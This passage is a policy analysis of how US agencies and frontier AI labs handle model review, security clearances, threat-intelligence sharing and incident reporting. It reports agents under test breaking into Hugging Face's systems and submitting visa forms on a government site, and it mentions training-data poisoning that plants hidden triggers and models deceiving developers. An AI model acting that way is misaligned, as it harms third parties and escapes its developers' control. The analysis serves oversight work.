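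The agency's interests could also distort the label. Its deputy director wants access to every model, which is a reason to set the threshold low to bring more of them into the scheme. But the NSA lost a tool in June when Commerce restricted Mythos 5, so its staff might hesitate to call a useful model dangerous if they thought another department would then take it away. Nobody outside can tell whether either motive has affected a decision. The Federation of American Scientists objects more generally that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no one outside to catch mistakes.

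The NSA's director answers to the defense secretary, which creates a further difficulty for any company in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would have to give an unreleased model to part of the department that designated it a supply-chain risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as Commerce, and expects the review to work as a classified intelligence function. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian agency, where she says "it can be seen and questioned".

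Moving everything to Commerce would make the process easier to question, but the testers would then know less about the attacks they are looking for. It would be better for the NSA to write and run the hardest tests and for someone else to make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists wants to involve federally funded research centres, which could check the evaluation standards while cleared agencies keep the final say. This would add time to a review that has only 30 days. A simpler protection, which the agencies could adopt without waiting for Congress, would be an access agreement that lets the NSA use the model only for testing until the trusted partners have it. The agreement could also require the NSA to report every flaw it finds in that period to whoever can fix it.

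## Security clearances and access to classified information

An NSA tester can discuss a classified finding only with lab staff who hold the right clearance. A lab cannot clear its own staff. The government, or a company the government already trusts, must start the process.

### From sponsorship to need to know

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. If a lab wants its head of security, an American citizen, to read a secret report on how a foreign spy service steals model weights, an agency can sponsor her. The lab can also sponsor her if it has a facility clearance and classified work for her to do. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* cites the federal rule that leaves the company to determine whether an employee needs access. A general interest in threats to the company is not enough.

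Applicants for a clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel, and friends and relatives abroad. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025), checks their answers against criminal, financial and other records. For a top secret clearance, investigators also interview applicants and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines on matters such as honesty, money troubles and foreign influence.

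A favourable decision only makes her eligible. The agency that owns the report must still agree that she needs it for her job. If the report belongs to an intelligence compartment, the agency must also nominate her for that compartment and have her sign another secrecy agreement. Contractors have complained about this last step for more than a year. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe an Air Force pilot that cut the time by 60 to 80 per cent and saved working hours worth about $100 million a year.

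At the same meeting in March, a defence official said that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure makes approval look easier than it is, because companies have little reason to sponsor people they expect to fail and some applicants give up. Even so, delay is a bigger risk than refusal for an eligible American.

### The company's own clearance

Despite its name, a facility clearance depends mainly on who owns and controls the company. Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that an agency or a cleared contractor must request the clearance and show a real need for classified access. The company's senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official must all be cleared. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides which other directors and owners need clearances. An investor who can veto the board's decisions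 may count as a key manager, even if he never visits the office.

Foreign investment can complicate clearances for labs that have raised money around the world. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, while state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Such stakes don't automatically disqualify a company from a clearance, but officials must first agree on a way to limit the investor's influence. If the investor has a small share and no board seat, a resolution excluding it from classified work may be enough. An investor with a controlling share may have to hand its voting rights to cleared Americans.

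The company must also disclose its foreign ties, including any agreement with a foreign person. Industry representatives said in March that answering the form's question about these agreements took months of internal coordination. An AI lab with business customers in dozens of countries would have far more agreements to list than a maker of radar parts.

Jones reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) receives 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and returns 67 per cent of them because something is missing or incomplete. DCSA publishes no average processing time, but Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. In its strategic plan, DCSA aims to finish vetting 90 per cent of packages within 14 days of receiving them, and to put any remedies for foreign ownership in place within 45 days on average.

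A facility clearance allows a lab's cleared staff to read classified information at a government office. The lab needs a separate approval to keep classified information on its own premises. The most sensitive intelligence requires a special room with controlled entry, alarms, soundproofing and a ban on phones. The room's computers connect only to classified networks, so a researcher cannot send a classified test to the lab's ordinary data centre. Industry representatives said accrediting facilities takes 12 to 18 months.

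### Waiting times and release dates

A lab's employees go through the clearance process as contractor staff. According to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, DCSA's latest figures show that contractor staff wait an average of 243 days for a top secret clearance and 197 days for a secret one.

Reported times for the whole government are shorter, but they exclude the slowest tenth of cases, whereas the contractor averages include all cases. For January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those with top secret access, and 85 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those with secret access. The targets were 75 and 40 days.

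None of these numbers is very reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations were recording their processing times inaccurately. The Performance Accountability Council has also published different figures for DCSA's backlog of investigations. Its main report for the spring quarter gives 121,000 cases, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000.

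Labs work on a much shorter cycle. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that found a median of 49 days between a leading lab's frontier releases in 2026. If our lab keeps to that pace, releases a model on 1 December 2026 and sponsors its head of security for a top secret clearance the same day, the average case runs like this:

| Date | Clearance | New models since 1 December |
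|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2026 | Paperwork complete after 20 days | None |
| 28 March 2027 | Investigation complete after another 97 days | Two |
| 1 August 2027 | Decision after another 126 days | Four, with a fifth due on 3 August |

If the government met its target of 75 days, she would have her clearance by mid-February, and the lab would have released one new model by then. If the lab also had to build and accredit a secure room, which takes 12 to 18 months, it would release between seven and eleven models before she could read the report at work.

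Clearance delays are less of a problem for planned work, because a lab employee needs one clearance for her job, not a new one for each model, and the lab can start the process early. The delays do the most damage when a crisis requires a specialist who has no clearance. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) lists clearance times among the main barriers to bringing outside experts into government in an emergency. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

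DCSA has sped up its investigations. On the older measure, which covers the fastest 90 per cent of cases, a high-risk investigation took 157 days in the summer of 2025 and 67 days by the following spring. But the faster investigations sent many more finished files to the adjudicators, who had a backlog of 12,000 cases by March, and adjudication is now the longest stage for contractors. Demand is also rising. A DCSA official quoted by Defense One (2026) expected some 43,000 clearance requests a year because the Pentagon is buying more from commercial companies. He wants AI to make the "little tiny decisions" in each case and assemble the evidence for a human analyst.

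### Foreign researchers and the cost of secrecy

Faster processing would not help many lab employees, because they are not US citizens. In rare cases, a non-citizen with special expertise can get a limited authorisation, but only up to the secret level. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who cannot get a clearance must be smaller, since that figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Labs do not publish that share. A naturalised citizen with parents in China can apply, but adjudicators will examine closely whether the Chinese government could use them to pressure her.

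Export law affects foreign staff even when nothing is classified. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An aerospace company can keep its controlled drawings in a restricted folder, but a frontier model can generate controlled information on demand, so a foreign researcher who tests it on chemical weapons might receive some in its answers. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models covered the company's foreign employees. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American labs from frontier models.

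A proposal in Just Security would have labs adapt the control plans that defence and semiconductor companies have used for decades. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs weapons tests would face questions about foreign travel, business ties and contacts. The few people able to copy model weights or disable safeguards would go through vetting close to the government's own. Some Chinese citizens would still have to stay out of weapons tests, because the arms-export rules set a policy of refusing them licences. But most foreign researchers could keep working, which makes the proposal better than a general ban.

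California law complicates such checks. A lab that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must tell her the scope of the inquiry and let her request a copy of the report. That is a sensible protection in an ordinary job, but it could warn a spy. In NSPM-11, the White House told security agencies to build partnerships with willing companies by early October 2026. These partnerships could include help with personnel vetting. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation. This would protect the sources, but an innocent researcher could lose her project over evidence that neither she nor her manager may see. She should at least be able to ask a second official to review the evidence.

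Labs have reason to worry about insiders. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, for allegedly hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that staff had long complained about how much information was open to everyone. Anyone who could access the company's code could see technical details of many projects, and restricting that access would hinder American spies as much as foreign ones.

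A clearance also restricts the people who get it. They must report many foreign contacts and all foreign travel, usually before they go. Those admitted to intelligence compartments must submit related writing for government review, even after they leave the job. Some researchers who are used to posting papers within weeks and speaking at conferences abroad will decide that the clearance isn't worth it.

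The hardest adjustment may be keeping secrets from colleagues. OpenAI already restricts some projects to staff whom it has formally "read in", and City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this has frustrated teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI can relax its own rules, but only the government can authorise the release of classified information. Suppose a lab's head of security learns from a classified report that a spy service has compromised one of the lab's software suppliers. She may be allowed to tell the engineers to drop the supplier but not to tell them why. They might comply once, but they would want a reason if the change would delay a launch by a month. Even without an explanation, the sudden change could tip off the spies.

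### Cleared engineers, former officials and Detachment 201

OpenAI has promised the Pentagon engineers and safety researchers with security clearances, but has not said how many it has. A safety researcher who sees the model fail at a classified task cannot describe the task to the team training the next version. She may be able to invent an unclassified task that triggers the same failure, so that the team could work on the problem without learning about the original task.

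Former officials who join a lab need a new sponsor to keep their access. A key manager who has gone 24 months without a clearance has to start again with a new questionnaire. The government can also withdraw access. Industry representatives complained in March that they had received no formal guidance on orders, dating back to January 2025, that removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials on company boards.

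In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise on modernisation. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. They were to take two weeks of training, much less than officers usually receive.

The obvious objection was that their companies sell to the military, or hope to. OpenAI received its Pentagon prototype agreement in the same month. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) quotes Army spokesman Steve Warren as answering that the four were "not making acquisition decisions" and that the Army wanted competition between suppliers. This was a weak reply, because an adviser can help his company without deciding what the Army buys. He may learn what the Army will want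 in two years, or persuade generals that they need the kind of product his company sells.

The Army's later answers are better. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) quotes an official as saying Sankar could not deal with any AI programme in his reserve role and had instead helped manage talent. When the Army added three more executives in June 2026, it said members' recusal from anything affecting their financial interests was "mandatory".

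The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* credits the first group with strategic advice on critical challenges. The rules make that advice safer but less valuable, since Sankar cannot advise on the technology he knows best. The Army could get more valuable advice from people who have left the industry and sold their shares. It could also publish each member's recusals so that rival suppliers could check them.

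### Five ways to widen access

| Approach | Who has proposed or tried it | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or interim clearances | DCSA is trying to speed up all cases | More adjudicators, or a longer wait for others | A spy gets in before the checks end |
| One-time briefings | The FBI, with banks in 2013 | Officials' time | A listener leaks or misremembers a secret |
| Declassified summaries | The nuclear-weapons agency, with Anthropic | Analysts' time | The text omits what matters or exposes a source |
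| Shared secure facilities | Congress, in a pilot scheme | Construction, guards and rent | One breach harms several companies |
| Government staff inside labs | The Pentagon, under a talent-exchange law | Agencies lose scarce experts for a time | Trade secrets reach a customer or a rival |

Giving priority to clearances for a few lab employees would delay other applicants very little. If each of six labs nominated ten security and safety staff, the 60 cases would add about 0.14 per cent to the 43,000 requests DCSA expects each year. An interim clearance could let these staff start classified work before the full investigation ends, although it usually does not cover compartmented intelligence. About 80 per cent of people in the government's vetting system start work early under a separate preliminary decision, which does not necessarily give them access to classified information.

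A one-time briefing suits an urgent warning. In 2013, for example, the FBI gave bank security officers one-day clearances so that it could tell them who was behind attacks on their websites. One-time access would work poorly for a testing project, because evaluators need to return to the same classified information for months.

Of the five, declassified summaries help a lab's foreign researchers most, because they can read them without a clearance. The list of warning signs used to build Anthropic's nuclear classifier served a similar purpose. Agencies could ask for such a summary at the start, before an analyst combines the useful finding with details of how a spy obtained it.

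Congress's pilot lets small contractors and universities do secret and top secret work on a provider's systems instead of building their own. A lab could also rent time on such systems. More ambitious plans would put the labs' main work behind government-grade security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the highest of five levels of protection for AI systems. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines the United States and its allies training frontier models jointly at heavily secured sites. These plans would protect model weights as well as government secrets, but they would cost vastly more than renting secure facilities and would change how the labs do research.

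A government engineer on loan to a lab would already hold a security clearance. Existing law lets the Pentagon exchange civilian employees with companies for three months to two years. The engineer couldn't share classified information with uncleared colleagues, but she could identify what would help them and ask her agency for a version they may read. The lab would need a firm promise that she would not report its prices or plans to the officials who negotiate its contracts.

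Giving more people access to classified information creates more chances for a leak. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that DCSA documented over 800 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. These counts don't show how serious the problems were, but they are a reason to clear a few people in the right jobs rather than whole departments.

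### Favouritism, capture and political pressure

The sponsorship rule favours companies that already work for the government. A lab with a classified contract can get its staff cleared and hear about threats, while a smaller lab with equally valuable model weights may have no sponsor. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor some people at private companies that have no classified contract, and a federal committee advises on access for them and for state, local and tribal officials. The Information Security Oversight Office's *SLTPS-PAC Committee Report* (2026) shows that the committee was still trying to strengthen its membership in July. Agencies could use Homeland Security sponsorship to brief every lab whose models meet a published standard, including labs that don't sell to the Pentagon.

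Capture is harder to guard against. An employee whose job requires a clearance has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agencies that control it. If she thinks the military is using a model recklessly, she cannot tell a journalist the details, and she may even hesitate to complain internally. A lab might also defer to its cleared staff on safety because nobody else can check what they know. Secret evidence can justify caution about a release, but cleared staff could also use it as an excuse to dismiss a colleague's objection.

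President Trump has already used clearances as a political weapon. In April 2025 he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of people at Krebs's employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, pending a review. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a lab could reasonably fear that its staff would lose access to classified information if it disputed contract terms.

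The government cannot permanently revoke a contractor employee's clearance without giving the employee a chance to contest the decision before an independent Pentagon office. In one year, that office's lawyers rejected 90 of 1,024 draft statements of the case against an employee because of factual or legal errors. But a suspension takes effect before any hearing, and judges have been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. The government can also invalidate a company's facility clearance, which stops the company from taking on new classified contracts until it fixes the problem. It did so 24 times in fiscal year 2025.

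Congress could require written reasons and a prompt hearing before any official suspends the clearances of a company's employees as a group, with an exception for emergencies. Agencies could still act at once against an individual they suspect of spying. Labs can also protect themselves by making sure no safety decision depends entirely on people whose access the government could remove overnight.

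## Sharing threat intelligence and reporting incidents

A lab's head of security can hold the right clearance and still not receive relevant intelligence, because an agency has to realise that a report concerns her company and send it in time. The agencies also depend on the labs for information, since a lab can see how foreign hackers use its model, and how the model behaves in tests, before anyone in government does.

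### What a lab needs to know about its attackers

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND sorted defences against such theft into five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the same scale and gives the attackers' resources for levels 3 to 5. The last column shows how long Gekker and colleagues think a lab would need to reach those levels.

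| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Not estimated |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Not estimated |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 experienced people, $1 million | About one year |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people, one year, $10 million | Two to three years |
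| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, nearly $1 billion | At least five years, with government help |

These times suggest that the labs had generally not reached level 3 in early 2026, but the estimates come from expert judgment and not from inspecting a particular company.

Level 5 requires computers with no connection to outside networks. It also requires counterintelligence agencies' help, which a company cannot buy. A lab therefore wants to know how much effort a foreign service is putting into attacking it, and only an intelligence agency is likely to know. If the service is running only its usual operations, level 4 may be enough for now. If the service has made the lab a top priority, the lab may have to move its most valuable weights to an isolated site and accept slower research.

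Insiders can get past many of these defences. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They also describe North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptops running so that the worker seems to be logging in from there.

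A list of addresses that have received laptops for suspect workers is much more useful to a lab than a warning that North Korea is interested in AI, because the lab can check the list against its staff records in an afternoon. An agency could often share such a list without revealing how it got the addresses. Gekker and colleagues want the NSA's AI Security Center to give labs more unclassified material of this kind about how foreign states approach their staff.

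An attacker may also want to change a model rather than steal it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Even so, it is a reason for a lab to want to know which websites or code repositories a foreign service is filling with poisoned text.

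Intelligence agencies can share some knowledge more easily by testing a lab's defences. Banerjee and Aarne propose that they try to break into the labs' systems with the companies' consent. A lab would learn which of its defences had failed, and the agency would not have to reveal why it chose that method of attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team exposed serious weaknesses in military networks using only publicly available tools.

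### What the labs see first

When a foreign operator uses an American model to attack someone, the lab can see the instructions behind the break-in, which the victim cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days closing accounts and alerting victims and the authorities. A rival lab that relied on the public announcement would have learned of the method about two months after Anthropic noticed the activity.

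Labs also see attempts to copy their models through distillation, in which the copier sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers, without access to the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so a lab can detect the copying only by comparing many accounts. Copying is even harder to detect when the questions are spread across several labs.

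Outsiders may not see dangerous behaviour by a lab's own AI systems, because much of it happens during training or testing. If an agent leaves the network meant to contain it, the lab's logs may be the only full record. An outside organisation that the agent reaches will see some of its effects, but may not know that an AI system caused them.

### The channels that exist

The NSA's AI Security Center is the most natural source of warnings about foreign hackers. It can publish advice for everyone or brief cleared staff privately. But a lab may be reluctant to report its weaknesses to the NSA because the agency does its own hacking.

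The FBI investigates spies and thieves inside the United States and can arrest them. It has a reason to keep its investigations quiet, because a warning to other labs might reach the suspect or spoil the evidence. A lab that calls the FBI may get expert help but then hear very little for months.

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook explaining how companies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative can voluntarily report attacks and flaws involving AI systems, and what the agency does with the reports (CISA, 2025). How well the procedure works depends on the people who handle the reports, and CISA has lost influence. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes the former cyber diplomat James Lewis as saying that a back-seat role focused on cybersecurity was probably the best one could expect for the agency. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce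 Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one attempt to strengthen CISA, a pilot scheme to bring in AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI labs' industry body, also have an agreement to share information about threats and flaws with each other. Their engineers can do this without waiting for an official. Banerjee and Aarne object that the agreement includes no government agencies and lacks the legal protections that companies need for sensitive material. Gekker and colleagues add that only some leading companies take part and that the sharing is not detailed or regular enough for day-to-day defence.

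The newest channel is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered in Executive Order 14409. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The Congressional Research Service gives the deadline as 2 July. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

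Suppose two labs' models find the same flaw in free software that thousands of hospitals use. Without coordination, both labs spend time confirming it, and the volunteers who maintain the software receive two long reports. Through Gold Eagle, the labs should learn that they are working on the same problem. Engineers from industry and government then check that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and help to fix it. Under the order, the clearinghouse must also coordinate distribution of the patch.

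This is a sensible response to models that find flaws faster than people can repair them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it covers the field, because the White House would not name the participants. Gold quotes officials describing them as "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies. In Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that developers of open-source AI models are included. Those developers, such as Nvidia, are a different group from the volunteers who maintain open-source software such as web servers.

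But Gold Eagle mostly helps other people's software, so a lab that suspects a spy on its staff or finds poisoned documents in its training data still has to choose between the older channels.

### An AI-ISAC, and for whom

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one industry exchange warnings with each other and the government. Banks and hospitals have them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

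The planned AI information-sharing centre has been slow to appear. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quotes him as saying that the administration wanted to "get that relationship right". There is no sign that the centre has opened since.

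Banerjee and Aarne object to the design. The plan describes sharing information about AI-security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, so its members would be banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI, and the companies that build the models would not be the focus. AI users do need help with security. Gekker and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity within a year, but only 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. But users need warnings about threats such as attackers hijacking a hospital's scheduling agent, while labs need to know if someone is trying to bribe their engineers.

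Banerjee and Aarne propose a group that would bring together the main AI developers, the large cloud companies, and the NSA, FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies would share profiles of attackers, details of unpublished software flaws and live alerts, and the companies would share incident reports and early signs of an attack campaign. Members would also discuss attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoned data, which the usual security feeds rarely cover.

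IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for sharing AI threat information through existing centres. IT-ISAC is the technology industry's centre, so a new one might compete with it for members. The argument is still strong for users of AI, because a bank would rather get one set of warnings from an organisation it already trusts. It is weaker for AI developers, whose most sensitive problems concern a handful of companies.

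An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) often removes a company's name before passing on its report, but if only five or six labs could have had the incident, the others will probably guess which one did. Since anonymity would give the members little protection, they would need enforceable rules on how they use what they learn.

### Lawsuits, antitrust and an act about to expire

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for a company that shares warnings. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious program's signature or a method of getting past a security control, and "defensive measures" against them. The Act protects a company from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing if the company follows the rules, which include removing irrelevant personal data. The government must keep the material out of public-records releases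 and may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

The act's protection has several gaps for AI developers. A company that shares information with the government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses Homeland Security's official process, so a lab that first phones a contact at the NSA may not be protected. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, which may leave out some distillation. It is also unclear whether a description of a model's strange behaviour counts as a cyber threat indicator if no attacker was involved.

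The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to check that the act protects whatever they give the clearinghouse. It also warns that plaintiffs could subpoena the data. For example, if a bank reported an unpatched flaw and attackers then used it to break in, the bank might have to give its customers' lawyers the report, which would show that it knew about the flaw.

Antitrust law is probably less of an obstacle than the labs fear. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Banerjee and Aarne argue that existing protections may not cover machine-learning attacks such as data poisoning, and want Homeland Security to create a safe harbour for sharing information about them. The department could clarify how it reads the law, but a new antitrust exemption would normally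 have to come from Congress. Companies face a greater risk from how they use the information. If rival labs agree to delay their releases or refuse the same customer, a court may see collusion even if their motive was safety.

A lab could face prosecution if its own agent breaks into a computer. In Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, the White House told the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions for illegal access to computers, including through AI agents. Prosecutors would usually have to prove intent, which is difficult if the agent acted against instructions. Even so, the risk gives labs' lawyers a reason to review every incident report carefully, although the White House also asked labs in the same order to cooperate voluntarily.

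The 2015 act may not last. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only for short periods. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, describes an extension to 30 January 2026 and a House proposal to continue the act until the end of September (FDD, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a later funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December.

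Most of industry wants a long renewal. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations wrote to Congress supporting Section 1706 of the House's defence bill, which would extend the act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. With the defence bill also in doubt, companies in early December had only days of guaranteed protection left.

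If the act lapsed, sharing would remain legal, but a cautious lawyer would want to approve each message. That could lengthen the delay from an hour to a week, so a warning about a three-day attack could arrive after the attack had ended.

Face-to-face discussions have lost protection too. The Department of Homeland Security used to run a council where infrastructure companies and officials could discuss incidents with some legal protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the founding document for its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, omits the council's liability protections. Companies can still attend, but their lawyers may advise them to say little.

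### Three incidents in 2026

**The attack on Hugging Face.** Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, alongside investigations by METR and Redwood, two outside research organisations. It is unclear when OpenAI first told a federal agency.

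Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack first, and OpenAI took a week after it ended to recognise the attackers as its own agents. A duty to report within, say, 72 hours would not have shortened that delay, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. A shared channel might have helped if Hugging Face had used it to send the attackers' network addresses immediately to every lab and cloud company, because OpenAI could then have searched its logs for them.

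Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. The public learned of this in the autumn. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on 17 October that officials had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems. He didn't say when officials told Anthropic this, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic or the government noticed first.

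Twenty unfinished forms did little harm, but the tests ran for months and the agents were using a live government website. Anthropic should have told the department after the first form if it knew early. If it didn't know, its monitoring repeatedly missed the same kind of mistake, and other labs would have benefited from learning how that happened.

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, in October. He allegedly plugged a recorder into a USB port behind a television and hid it in toilet paper, according to Asianet Newsable. The complaint says people used the conference room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, but did not claim that a foreign state was involved.

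OpenAI and the FBI evidently knew about the device before the arrest became public. The public record does not show when someone found the device, when OpenAI called the FBI, or when other labs received a warning. The FBI had a good reason to protect its investigation, but it could have told other labs to check behind their televisions without naming a company or a suspect.

### Assessing threats together

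Agencies and labs often have different information about the same threat. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts from several organisations work on the same cases and combine what they know. Gekker and colleagues suggest that an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) could do similar work when an incident affects several companies.

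A made-up example shows how labs and agencies could gain from sharing intelligence. Suppose that one in every 1,000 suspicious groups of accounts at a lab belongs to a foreign intelligence service. The lab notices a pattern in one group that is 20 times as common in these state-run groups as in others, which raises the probability that the group is state-run to about 2 per cent. The NSA separately has a clue about the same group that is 50 times as common in state-run groups, which on its own raises the probability to about 5 per cent. Neither clue alone would justify an urgent response, but together they raise the probability to about 50 per cent if they are independent. If both are based on the same network address, the analysts have counted the same evidence twice and the true probability is much lower. This is a reason for analysts to discuss their evidence rather than just exchange scores.

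After the attacks of September 2001, states and cities set up dozens of fusion centres with federal support. A Senate investigation in 2012 found that much of their reporting was poor, late or unrelated to terrorism. An AI fusion centre might avoid some of these problems because it would have a narrower subject and far fewer members. But it would still need good analysts who understand both machine learning and espionage, and they are scarce.

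The hardest objection to a threat-sharing centre is privacy, because labs hold private conversations from huge numbers of people. A centre that at first shared information about the accounts of suspected spies could become a way for agencies to get other users' chats without a warrant. The labs could limit this risk by searching their own records and sending only those that match a request, and by publishing how many requests they receive.

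### Compulsory incident reports

Clayton wants AI companies to report incidents quickly, and MeriTalk says the White House task force he leads is considering making this mandatory. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. He also says developers are responsible when their products hack someone. Combining mandatory reporting with this responsibility requires care, because a company that expects a penalty for each incident has less reason to look for incidents.

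A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the law's definitions of an incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, though one covers a model that deceives its developer in ways that greatly increase the risk of such harm. The visa applications would almost certainly fall outside these definitions, and the Hugging Face attack might too.

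What triggers a report matters more than the deadline. A federal rule limited to serious harm would not cover the visa case. A rule about unauthorised access would cover the attack on Hugging Face but perhaps not the visa applications, since anyone may fill in a form on a public website. It would be better to require a report whenever an agent does something its developer did not intend on someone else's system, which would cover both cases. The recording device would need a separate rule about espionage and the theft of secrets, with reports going to the FBI rather than an AI office.

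Requiring a report whenever an AI agent does something unintended would produce many trivial reports, such as when an agent clicks on the wrong link. Officials could ask for monthly totals of minor events and reserve urgent reports for cases in which an agent got past a security control, contacted a government system or affected many people. A first report could be a few lines long, with an explanation to follow once engineers understand what happened.

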